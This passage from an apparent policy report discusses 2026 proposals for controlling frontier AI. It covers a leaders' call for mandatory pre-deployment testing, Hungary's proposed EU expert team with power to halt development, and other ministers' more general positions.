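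Most of the political proposals of 2026 stop short of requiring approval before release. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen joined leaders including Germany's chancellor and Canada's prime minister in a statement published on the Finnish president's website, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders called for companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They also suggested exploring an international institution that could set standards and bring states together when models cross certain capability levels. They did not ask for an authority to decide whether each model may be released.

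Hungary went further in October, when it circulated an informal paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. According to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026), the experts could join a company's work during development and testing, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop development of a model they considered dangerous. Tanács, the Hungarian technology minister, argued on 1 December that voluntary promises by AI companies were not enough.

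This plan is not strictly pre-market approval, because a company would not need permission before each release. It is stronger in one respect, because the experts could intervene months before a model was ready for release. The plan could therefore have covered the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. It would also make the slippery-slope objection much more serious, because a company would find it hard to ignore a casual remark from an expert who sat in its offices and could halt its work.

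Other ministers at the December meeting spoke more generally about safety. The French minister wanted Europe to help shape safety frameworks, while her German colleague stressed that Europe had to catch up in developing advanced models, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. The article mentions no other minister who backed a power to stop development. Hungary also can't formally propose an EU law in this field. Only the Commission can, and it has not proposed one that would require approval for models.
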